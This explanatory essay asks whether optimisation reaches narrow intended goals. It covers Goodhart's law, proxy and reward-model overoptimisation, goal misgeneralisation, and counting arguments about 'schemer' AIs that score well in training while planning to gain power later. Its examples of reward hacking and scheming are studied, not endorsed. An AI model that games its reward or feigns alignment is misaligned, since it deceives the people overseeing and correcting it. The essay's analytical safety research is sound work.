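# Whether optimisation reliably reaches narrow intended goals

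## What it means to reach an intended goal

Optimisation is any process that searches among possibilities and keeps those that score higher on some measure. Engineers optimise when they try different beam thicknesses until a bridge is both light and strong, and breeders do when they mate the best milkers in a herd. The program that trains a chatbot also optimises. Natural selection fits the definition too, although nobody runs it, because organisms vary and the traits of those that leave more descendants become common. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) sets out the standard form of the idea in computer science, which has an objective function that gives every candidate a number and a feasible region, the set of candidates the search may consider.

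The intended goal of an optimisation process is the outcome that the people running it want, whether or not they have written it down. The objective is what the process scores, such as a reward, a loss or a test result. The two often differ because much of what people want is hard to measure, so they score a measurable proxy instead. A farmer who wants healthy, profitable cows may score litres of milk per day. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the standard example from AI. Developers optimise a language model to predict the next word, but they want a product that gives people accurate and useful information, which overlaps only partly with predicting the next word.

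Searches of all these kinds end in small regions of very large spaces. How often is that region the one somebody had in mind?

### Who sets the measure and who understands the product

Designers build a thing from an understanding of how it will work. Martins and Ning's textbook on engineering design describes the usual process, in which engineers first compare rough concepts using simplified models and intuition, then use better models to revise the chosen concept, and settle every detail only at the end. Selection means keeping the variants that score well, which doesn't require understanding how they work. For example, a breeder can raise a herd's milk yield without knowing which genes are responsible.

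In machine learning, developers write the measure of success, as engineers do, but a training program finds the system's inner workings. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output.

| Process | Who sets the measure | Who understands how the product works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering design | The engineer or the client | The engineer, through models of the product |
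| Breeding | The breeder | Nobody has to; the breeder judges by results |
| Natural selection | Nobody | Nobody |
| Machine learning | The developers, who write the loss or reward | The developers understand the training procedure well and the trained network only in part |

The last column matters most when conditions change. An engineer with a good model can calculate how a bridge will behave under a load it has never carried, whereas a breeder or the developer of a newly trained network mainly has a record of what scored well in tests. Mature safety-critical industries can often demand numerical reliability thresholds, but according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

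### How training adjusts a network

Gradient descent is the basic procedure, and a toy case from Flint shows how it works. A program has to find the square root of two by minimising the objective (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. The program starts with a guess, x = 1, and calculates the slope of the objective there, which is 4x(x² − 2) = −4. It then moves x slightly downhill. With a step size of 0.001, the new guess is 1.004. It repeats this until the slope is almost flat, at about x = 1.41421. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the next steps start to move it back towards the square root.

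Even this program settles on an answer only from a limited range of first guesses, although Flint's essay says that any number will do. From x = 100, each step overshoots by more than the last and the guess diverges. From x = −1, the program settles at −1.41421, an unwanted answer that still scores perfectly because squaring removes the sign.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The largest networks have billions or trillions of weights. The training program runs examples through the network, measures the error with a loss, calculates how the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly at once to reduce it. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an output without a model answer to copy, and a reward scores that output. The score may come from human raters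 or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The program then adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely.

These calculations use only the loss or the reward, not what the developers meant or why the network behaved well. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that an AI that pursues reward for its own sake and an AI with some almost arbitrary long-term goal could both produce the behaviour that reinforcement learning favours.

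### Narrowness in bits

A narrow target is a set of acceptable outcomes that is a very small fraction of the possible ones. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring narrowness by ranking all possible outcomes by preference, counting those at least as good as the one achieved, and dividing by the total. If that fraction is p, the narrowness in bits is log₂(1/p), which is the number of times one must halve the set of possible outcomes to reach a subset of that size. A one-in-a-million outcome is about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million, and a one-in-a-trillion outcome is about 40.

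Any figure for the amount of optimisation depends on what counts as the unoptimised case. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, represents that case as a default distribution, meaning the outcomes one would expect if nobody acted or if everyone did the usual thing. Suppose that one pet dog in a thousand could guide a blind person without training, and that one in eight dogs bred for the work could (both figures are invented). The same capable dog would then represent about 10 bits of optimisation measured against pets, but 3 bits measured against dogs bred for the work.

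The figure also doesn't measure difficulty. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that it leaves out the number of trials. One of them compared two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and the other with many. The highest point may be equally rare in both, but a climber who always walks uphill will find it on the single hill and may get stuck on a lower hill in the other landscape. Yudkowsky replied that the measure was never meant to describe a space relative to a particular search method. The square-root program illustrates the objection. Its target is one of a million numbers with five decimal places between 0 and 10, which makes it a 20-bit target. Blind guessing would take about a million tries, while gradient descent reaches the target from any positive start in that range.

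The power of a search, measured in bits, also depends on how the outcomes are ranked. A search can find an outcome that is in the top millionth by test score but barely in the top half by what its owners wanted. That is about 20 bits of optimisation towards the objective and one towards the intended goal.

### What "reliably" has to specify

The claim that a process reliably reaches its goal means very little without a stated tolerance, number of attempts and range of conditions.

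Tolerance, meaning how far a system can deviate from a goal and still count as reaching it, comes first because it can determine the answer alone. *Misalignment* usually means that an AI system has goals its makers or users did not want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper that explains why sceptics doubt catastrophic predictions about AI, notes that on a strict definition a system is misaligned if it puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Misalignment of that sort would be unsurprising. Nearly every trained system fails a standard that allows no deviation, though the same systems may all meet one that rules out only disaster. Tolerance also affects narrowness, since doubling the set of acceptable outcomes makes the target one bit less narrow.

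More attempts can raise or lower the chance of reaching a goal, depending on whether one success is enough or every attempt must succeed. Suppose a process succeeds nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent. If its owners can inspect the results and discard failures, three attempts give them at least one success 99.9% of the time. If ten separate uses must all succeed, the chance is only about 35%. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) draws a related distinction. Some searches construct a candidate, get a score for it and try again, and only the final output matters. A heat-seeking missile travels only one path, and the full result is known too late to use. As the resources needed to evaluate a candidate grow without limit, the first kind of search turns into the second, because it has to propose a single option and make it a good one. Training a network resembles the first kind,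 while using the trained network for a task where mistakes are permanent seems closer to the missile.

Whether a system reliably reaches a goal also depends on the range of conditions considered. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting points towards a small set of end states despite disturbances, and gives the example of a crew building a house from a blueprint. If some walls are knocked down at night, the crew rebuilds them the next day, but if the materials are destroyed or the crew is removed, no house gets built. Every such system has limits like these, and anyone relying on one has to know roughly where they lie. In machine learning, the usual problem is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use.

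### Four ways to miss

A guide dog school's intended goal might be a dog that leads a blind person safely anywhere in town, while its objective is the dog's score on an indoor course with kerbs, barriers and people walking across.

A **specification error** is a difference between the objective and the intended goal. The course has no stairs, so a dog can earn full marks without ever having encountered a staircase, and the school will send it out as fully qualified. This error existed before the first dog ran the course.

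**Proxy optimisation.** Suppose the course now has stairs and is a decent test, so that among ordinary dogs the better guides score higher. The school tests five hundred dogs and keeps the top five. Some of the five are superb guides. Others are there partly because they like polished floors and don't mind echoes, which earns points in a hall but doesn't help in the street. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to track its goal less well once somebody optimises it. How bad this gets depends partly on the optimisation pressure, which is greater when the school picks five dogs from five hundred than from ten. Reward hacking is the blatant form, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the objective instead of doing the task, like a dog that follows the examiner's glances to know where to turn. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI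 systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but didn't make the answers more accurate.

Writers on AI often call both problems goal misspecification, though they need different repairs. The school can add stairs to the course in an afternoon, but hard selection will still exploit whatever imperfections remain.

**Misgeneralisation.** Suppose the course is complete and the marking fair, but the layout never changes. A dog that has learned to avoid obstacles and a dog that has learned the route get the same marks. In town, the second dog confidently follows its route into a parked van. This is goal misgeneralisation: a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one, although its training objective was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how this arises in a network. Two different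 settings of the weights can do equally well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random initial weights, and on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. The paper's definition requires that the system could still do the intended task in the new conditions, and the provisional test is whether a little extra tuning would get it to do so. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it.

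In an **execution failure**, the dog has learned the right thing but errs, perhaps because it sees a squirrel or the rain confuses it. Shah and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the distinction matters in practice. If a system plans using a learned model of the world and a learned sense of what is rewarding, improving the world model would probably make it less clumsy in new situations. But if its sense of reward is skewed, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong end. More practice helps a dog that errs, but practice on an unchanged course may only reinforce the route learned by a dog with the wrong goal.

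These misses can look identical from the outside. If a dog and its owner fall on a staircase, the school can look for the cause by applying its own marking to the accident. If the dog loses no marks, the objective is at fault. If it loses marks, the objective was sound, and the dog either learned the wrong thing or performed badly on the day. Repeating the walk helps to separate these two causes, since lapses of attention vary from day to day and a memorised route does not. Proxy optimisation is harder to detect because it need not show in any single walk. The school would have to compare course scores with performance in town among its most highly selected dogs, where the two are most likely to diverge.

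### Three views of the answer

One camp holds that developers of powerful AI will miss their intended goals by default. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues that setting an AI's goals so as to avoid conflict with humans is difficult and perhaps intractable, and traces the danger to the two methods developers now use, imitation of human answers and reinforcement learning. Others hold that processes directed at a goal usually end up close to it. They dispute that the number of possible goals is evidence of how likely a deliberate attempt is to succeed, and they expect the typical miss to be small enough to tolerate. A third view is that neither answer holds in general, and that success depends on whether the builders get prompt and accurate feedback, have a theory that covers untested cases, and can recover from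 the first failure.

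## Arguments from how small the target is

The best-known abstract argument for expecting AI developers to miss their goals works by counting the goals an AI could have:

1. A trained AI system could end up with any of an enormous number of goals.
2. Only a tiny fraction of those goals would be acceptable to the people who built it.
3. Training gives no strong reason to expect the system to land in that fraction.
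4. So it will probably land somewhere else.

People disagree mainly about whether training is as undirected as step 3 implies, and also about how few of the possible goals are acceptable. Hardly anyone disputes that there are many possible goals. Without step 3, the argument would rule out most of engineering. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examines one version of the argument at length, points out that almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but it doesn't follow that cars are hard to build. Anyone who argues from the rarity of good goals therefore has to explain why developers won't be able to select for them well enough.

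### What training leaves open

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that training can miss its intended goal because many different motives fit the same training. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humanity, would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. In the book's online supplement, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks from its owner, or bright colours, and would most likely acquire a mixture of such preferences. Any of these would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour once the AI was much smarter or had more control over its surroundings. Similarly, evolution shaped humans to reproduce, yet most people have no desire to donate to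 sperm banks.

Another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, argues that few motives would be good enough. Suppose a superintelligence had millions of preferences, including a slight one for "free people getting what they want", and spent a billionth of the universe's resources on it. The AI could satisfy that preference in ways that are bad for people. It could grant every wish, in which case somebody would soon wish for the end of humanity. It could govern people by the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It could also count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares present these as illustrations and expect the real outcome to be stranger. They conclude that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. They think developers who rush to build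 superintelligence will probably miss it and that even a near miss would probably be catastrophic, but they don't claim that nobody could ever hit it.

### Carlsmith's count of schemers

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) applies the argument to schemers, his term for AIs that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is one bounded stretch of training. A non-schemer that scores well has to want something fairly specific, such as gold coins, something that tracks them very closely, or the reward itself. But a schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode. If it wants as many paperclips or staples as possible over all time, it has a reason to collect coins now, because a low score would lead the training program to alter its goals. So among the models that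 score well, there are in some sense more schemers than non-schemers.

This argument is better than the one about car parts because it starts from the premise that training eliminates every model with a low score. Its conclusion is that schemers still make up most of the models that remain.

In what Carlsmith calls the strict version, training will probably produce a schemer simply because schemers outnumber non-schemers among high-scoring models. He doesn't accept this inference, because it treats gradient descent as equally likely to select every high-scoring model, although schemers and non-schemers may differ in ways that affect training. He compares it to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner. Bob's area may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant.

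Training may avoid schemers even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals. Carlsmith uses a made-up figure of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and he understands that training a very large model may involve more than a million steps. But the extra steps help only if something in training favours non-schemers, and reward creates no pressure to change a schemer that already earns it in full. Carlsmith suggests that training might favour non-schemers because a model that has to reason about its hidden plans has less computation left for the task.

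Carlsmith does find the version he calls the hazy counting argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good account of why training would avoid them. The number of goals that could lead to scheming still matters in this version. A model could also behave well because it wanted the laboratory's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith gives that idea no comparable weight because hardly any goals would lead to it.

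Carlsmith admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled. He puts the risk of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its own situation and has gone through ordinary training on long real-world tasks. He bases this estimate on judgement rather than a count of goals. In *Summing up "Scheming AIs"*, he asks why anyone would assume that training had produced a non-schemer if many goals lead to scheming and schemers score close to the maximum. Critics reply that the number of goals that lead to scheming is no evidence that training will select one of them.

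### Aimed guns and overfitted networks

The philosopher Will MacAskill objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's book by arguing that most directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but that this is little evidence about whether he would hit it when aiming. One defender of the book replied that if the target is somewhere past the Moon and MacAskill has a musket, we can confidently predict that he will miss.

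The defender points to problems with the available methods. Developers could write human values down formally, but philosophers have attempted this for millennia with modest progress. Developers could instead train an AI to want to work out those values for itself, but no laboratory has a training target known to produce that motive. On this view, training an AI to imitate human behaviour wouldn't be enough either, because that behaviour comes from inconsistent drives.

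This answer may be right, but it no longer depends much on how many wrong goals there are. People know that a musket can't reach the Moon because they know how muskets work, not because they have counted the wrong directions. Similarly, the argument that training will miss the intended goal now rests on a claim about what training methods can do, which needs evidence about those methods.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, went further and attacked the inference itself with a parody about overfitting, which happens when a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. In the parody, they argue that a network that does well on new examples has to compute something fairly specific, while an overfitted network can do almost anything on examples it hasn't seen. There are therefore "more" overfitted networks, so training should nearly always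 produce one.

In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 10,000² = 100,000,000 possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every problem, a number with about 430 million digits. Requiring the 992 training answers to be correct leaves 19,999^99,999,008 assignments, which is also a number with about 430 million digits. Almost all of these assignments give nonsense on the remaining problems. A network picked at random from this set would have no realistic chance of adding correctly, but the real networks did generalise to new problems. By the same reasoning, wider networks should generalise worse because they can represent more functions, but they usually generalise better.

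Real networks can represent bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by adding a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on held-out examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though the bad solutions lay close to the good one. So gradient descent has an inductive bias that steers it past a great many bad networks.

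Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one lists the outcomes. The classic demonstration is Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. A count of possible AIs has the same problem, since counting goals, behaviours or settings of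 the weights can give different odds.

They also doubt that an AI contains a separate goal that could be counted. In their view, to talk about an AI's goals is to summarise its behaviour, which comes from patterns in the training data. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Whether the overfitting parody carries over

Some readers replied that overfitting is a poor comparison because researchers had already solved it. The people who first trained neural networks presumably ran into it, and later ones avoid it by using techniques that somebody found. Nobody has yet found such techniques for scheming. This reply has some force, although it doesn't explain why wider networks tend to generalise better. More importantly, I think researchers could fix overfitting because it shows up as soon as they test a network on held-out examples.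 A capable schemer would do well on those examples too, so the same test wouldn't reveal it.

Another group of readers tried to repair the count by giving simpler goals more weight. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters than complicated ones do, so counting parameter settings correctly predicts that networks generalise. This rescues the counting argument from the parody, but its conclusion now depends mostly on how the goals are weighted. One critic of the repair gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible value for the coin's bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that it is close to 0.6.

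The most useful reply is that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike a network that adds numbers, could know it is in training and decide to give correct answers for ulterior reasons. Nearly any goal would then fit the training data, because giving the right answers would serve nearly any goal. If this is right, the good record of ordinary networks is weak evidence about such systems.

The parody shows that we can't infer from rarity alone what training will produce, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 0.1%. For that, Belrose and Pope need their further claims about inductive bias. One is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. Those claims may be true, but they are about how training works in practice and need testing on systems capable of scheming.

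### The weasel program

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the argument about AI goals to one that creationists make about proteins. They calculate a tiny chance, such as one in 10⁷⁷, that a working protein would assemble itself, and conclude that evolution could never have found it. The calculation assumes that everything has to appear at once and ignores that working designs tend to resemble other working designs. The proteins that people use to see red and green are about 96% similar, so evolving one from the other is much easier than evolving either from scratch.

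Richard Dawkins illustrated the power of gradual selection in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program that searches for a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, counting spaces, and each can be any of 27 symbols (the 26 letters and the space). There are 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, possible strings, so it takes about 133 bits to specify the target. A computer that guessed a billion strings per second would need something like 10²³ years to find it.

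Dawkins's program starts with a random string and makes many copies of it, with occasional random errors. It keeps the copy that matches the target phrase in the most places and repeats the process with that copy. His runs found the phrase in 41 to 64 generations.

A rough calculation shows why the search is so quick if the program makes 100 copies per generation and redraws each character with a probability of 0.05. When nearly every character is wrong, at least one of the 100 copies almost always gains a correct one. Progress is slowest at the end. With one character still wrong, a given copy fixes it with a probability of 0.05/27, or about 0.0019, and leaves the other 27 intact with a probability of about 0.26. About one copy in 2,000 therefore completes the phrase, so this last step takes about 20 generations. The whole search takes roughly 80 generations, or 8,000 strings.

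If only a perfect match earned a point, the target would be just as rare, but a string with 27 correct characters would score the same as one with none, and the program would be back to guessing blindly among 10⁴⁰ strings. As in the square-root example, a score that gives credit for partial success makes a rare target easy to reach.

The program also had the complete answer from the start, because Dawkins wrote the phrase into the score. He warned that natural selection has no such distant target. If he had typed MEASLE instead of WEASEL, the program would have found the wrong phrase just as fast. The weasel program is therefore good evidence that a search with informative feedback reaches the target it is scored on, but no evidence that the score captures what somebody meant. Yudkowsky and Soares's barn painter fails because its score doesn't capture the intended goal. A score for red barns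 can't distinguish an AI that cares about the barn from one that likes bright colours.

Gyges argues that developers search outwards from human data and existing systems in fairly small steps, so they aren't drawing minds at random. That seems right, and it is a good answer to anyone who reasons from the space of all possible minds. But the argument has the same limit, because unwanted designs can also be nearby, as Goldstein's poisoned networks were. Gyges accepts that things could go very wrong if developers badly misjudged how large a step they had taken or how well they understood their existing systems.

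### How wide the target is

These points don't settle whether acceptable goals are as rare as the argument assumes. Yudkowsky has long held that human value is fragile, so leaving out one component can ruin the result. His example from 2009, which he and Soares repeat in the book's supplement, is a superintelligence that shares every human value except a liking for novelty. It would steer towards a future in which people live the same "best" day over and over. The example is meant to illustrate fragility, not to predict what will happen. They think engineers skilled enough to get everything else right would almost surely be able to stop the AI before they finished.

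Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that small differences in values are catastrophic. People value different things, and probably still would after long reflection, so "human values" covers a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, a future shaped by the AI would be no worse in expectation, from any one person's point of view, than a future shaped by other people. She also notes that image generators produce convincing human faces although nobody gave them a full list of what a face needs. This shows that a program can learn a complicated concept closely, but it is weaker evidence about motives, because developers can't check motives by looking at them, as they can with a picture of a face.

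Yudkowsky and Soares accept that one could, in principle, build an AI that is motivated to do what people mean, by pointing it at humans and at what those humans are trying to do. Nobody would then have to list every human value and weight it correctly, so the target would be much easier to describe. They still think today's training methods could not produce such an AI, partly because it would have to acquire the right notion of "humans" and of what they are trying to do.

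Carlsmith has since argued that safe AI motivations don't have to be closely human-like. An AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, and many of the systems people want are of this kind. If the barn painter likes smooth arm movements, nobody should give it permanent control of the world, since it might fill the world with smoothly moving arms. But it is fine as a painter if it stops when its owner tells it to and never tries to seize power. The set of motives that would make an AI a safe worker is presumably far larger than the set that would make it a good ruler, which may be tiny.

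Much of the disagreement about how wide the target is thus comes from different assumptions about what the AI will be doing. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI that becomes powerful enough to remake the world and cut humans out of its decisions, so small errors could be permanent. A wider range of motives is acceptable for Carlsmith's worker, but only as long as people can still correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI's willingness to accept correction more important than getting its values exactly right, but they expect that willingness to be difficult to maintain as AI becomes more capable.

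## What happens to the true goal when a proxy is selected hard

The effect of hard selection on a proxy depends on how the proxy differs from the intended goal. In simple models one can calculate this effect, which ranges from a slightly smaller gain than expected to unlimited harm.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise:

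- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets good players on average, but not the best ones.
- In extremal Goodhart, selection goes so far that the usual relationship breaks down. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be long. A scoring program may learn to reward length, and padding then earns points.
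- In adversarial Goodhart, somebody manipulates the proxy, like a player who wears thick insoles when the coach measures him.

According to *Embedded Agency*, regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to deal with, because ordinary statistics can correct for it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is abrupt.

### The simplest case

Suppose each candidate has a true value V and a proxy score U = V + X, where X is an error independent of V. V and X are normally distributed with mean 0 and variances a and b. The expected true value of a candidate with proxy score x is then kx, where k = a/(a + b) is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true value.

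The remainder V − kU has covariance a − k(a + b) with U, which is zero because k = a/(a + b). The remainder and U are jointly normal, so zero covariance means they are independent. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the value of U, and the expected true value is kx when U = x.

Suppose both variances are 1 and we pick the best of 1,000 candidates by proxy. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy's standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, so the winner's proxy score is about 4.6 on average. Its true value is about half that, 2.3. Picking by true value instead would give about 3.2.

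So half of the winner's score is luck. Selecting on the proxy was still well worth doing, since a random pick has an expected value of 0 and the winner is worse than the average candidate only about one time in a thousand. Selecting directly on the true value, though, would do equally well with only fifty-odd candidates. Searching more candidates keeps improving the result. With a million, the winner's proxy score is about 6.9 and its true value is about 3.4, compared with 4.9 for direct selection.

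The statistical correction is to multiply each score by its own k. If every candidate took the same test, this shrinks all the scores by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. It can change the ranking when some tests are more accurate than others. A score of 4 on a test with error variance 1 implies an expected true value of 2, while a score of 3 on a test with error variance 0.25 implies 2.4, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also suggests combining several proxies. In the earlier example, averaging four proxies with independent errors would raise the winner's true value from 2.3 to about 2.9.

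Majka and El-Mhamdi's main result drops the assumption that error is independent of true value. If true value has variance a, error has variance b, and their covariance is c, the share of a high score expected to be true value becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This share is positive as long as true value varies more than error does, so the expected true value keeps rising as selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers fades to zero. The correlation fades because the top scorers all have nearly the same score, which leaves little variation for their true values to correlate with.

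In all these cases, expected true value is a linear function of the proxy, so the normal model cannot account for a proxy that helps at first and does harm later.

### Why the tails matter

A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns have heavy tails, while human height has light ones, and nobody has ever been twice the average height.

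When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, true value makes little difference to which candidates get the highest scores. Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an error, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x of at least 1, and only candidates scoring above 100 are selected. A candidate with a true value of 0 needs an error above 100, and one with a true value of 1 needs an error above 99, so the second is only about 3% more likely to be selected. With standard normal errors and a threshold of 5, the second would be about 110 times as likely to be selected as the first.

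The table shows the effect when true value is normally distributed with variance 1. The heavy-tailed errors just described have a variance of 0.75, slightly smaller than the normal errors' variance of 1.

| Share of candidates kept | Average true value with normal errors | Average true value with heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
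| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

Mild selection works about equally well in both columns. With harder selection, the values in the heavy-tailed column fall back towards 0, the average without any selection.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the expected true value approaches the population average under harder and harder selection on a proxy, for a broad class of distributions. The proof assumes that the proxy's error is independent of true value and has a well-behaved heavy tail, and that the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter. If the error is independent but its tail falls faster than any exponential, the expected true value rises without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound.

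Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in language models trained on human feedback. Developers train a reward model, a network that predicts how human raters would judge an answer, and then adjust the language model to earn high predicted rewards. They usually subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for each answer differ from the original model's. They hope that a model that stays close to the original will keep giving answers that the reward model can score accurately.

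This precaution fails when rewards are heavy-tailed, because a model can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally collect an enormous reward. Suppose again that the original model's rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³. A new model that gives an answer worth over a million once in 100,000 tries, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If those rewards come from errors, users gain essentially nothing. This result holds even if errors aren't independent of true value. However, it only proves that such a model exists, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely produce a different one.

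They also looked for heavy tails in two fairly small, openly available reward models. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, the rewards looked roughly normal. Tests on 30,000 strings of random text gave the same result for one model and an ambiguous result for the other. A search for text with extreme rewards found none large enough to matter. This is decent evidence that those reward models were light-tailed, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

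### Useless selection and harmful selection

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify cases by the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers. Under a weak Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to about zero, and further selection is at worst useless. Under a strong one, it turns negative, so further selection does harm. For most of their results, they too assume that error is independent of true value.

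Their clearest weak case has true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors that follow an exponential distribution. If the errors average 0.1, the average true value of the selected candidates reaches about 0.9 when selection is narrowed to the top tenth. Narrowing it further, even to one candidate in a million, doesn't raise that average. An exponential error that exceeds a threshold does so by the same average amount however high the threshold is, so among the selected candidates a higher score doesn't indicate a higher true value.

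The law becomes strong if the errors follow the 1/x³ distribution from the table instead of the exponential one. Errors that clear a bar then exceed it, on average, by an amount proportional to its height. Among candidates who score above 10, those with a true value of 0 have an average score of 15, and those with a true value of 1 have an average score of 14.5. The very highest scores are therefore slight evidence of a worse candidate. Harder selection lowers the average true value, though in this model only back to where it was without selection.

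Heavy tails can also help when true value has a heavier tail than error. An extremely high score then probably belongs to a candidate with extremely high true value, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between score and true value among top scorers approaches 1.

One proposed rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that the fraction of candidates kept should be no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of true value. By this rule, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal can be used to pick the top 14%, but picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If errors were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.99 would keep the proxy informative down to about one candidate in 50 billion. The rule is only a warning, however. In one case where both true value and error had heavy tails, harm began at about one candidate in four million rather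 than one in 256.

### When error depends on value

Assuming that the error is independent of the true value makes the mathematics manageable, but Kwa and colleagues say that this assumption seems to fail in practice. In one of their examples, true value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is exact except for candidates with true values between −1 and 1, for whom it has a normal error of variance 4. The error averages zero at every true value and has no heavy tail. Even so, a very high score nearly always belongs to a candidate in that range with a large positive error, because true values that high are far rarer than such errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value of the top scorers approaches 0 as selection gets harder. It actually approaches 1, because the better candidates in that range are more likely to score very highly. The example still shows that hard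 selection can do poorly, since about one unselected candidate in six has a true value above 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which the error's tail is thickest for the worst candidates. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, so checking only averages and variances would not reveal the problem. As selection gets harder, the expected true value falls without limit.

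When error depends on true value, a lighter error tail doesn't reliably make selection safer. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur mostly in candidates of low value. True values average 1 and can't go below 0. Suppose selection keeps only candidates that score above 100 times the smallest possible error. If the chance of an error exceeding x times that minimum is 1/x², the true value of the candidates kept averages about one ten-thousandth. If the chance is 1/x³, a lighter tail, it averages about one millionth.

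El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user, who gradually comes to prefer whatever the program has been showing. The proxy underestimates how strong this effect is. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the proxy had a seemingly strong correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Yet the version with the best proxy score scored only 986 on the true goal, while the highest true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

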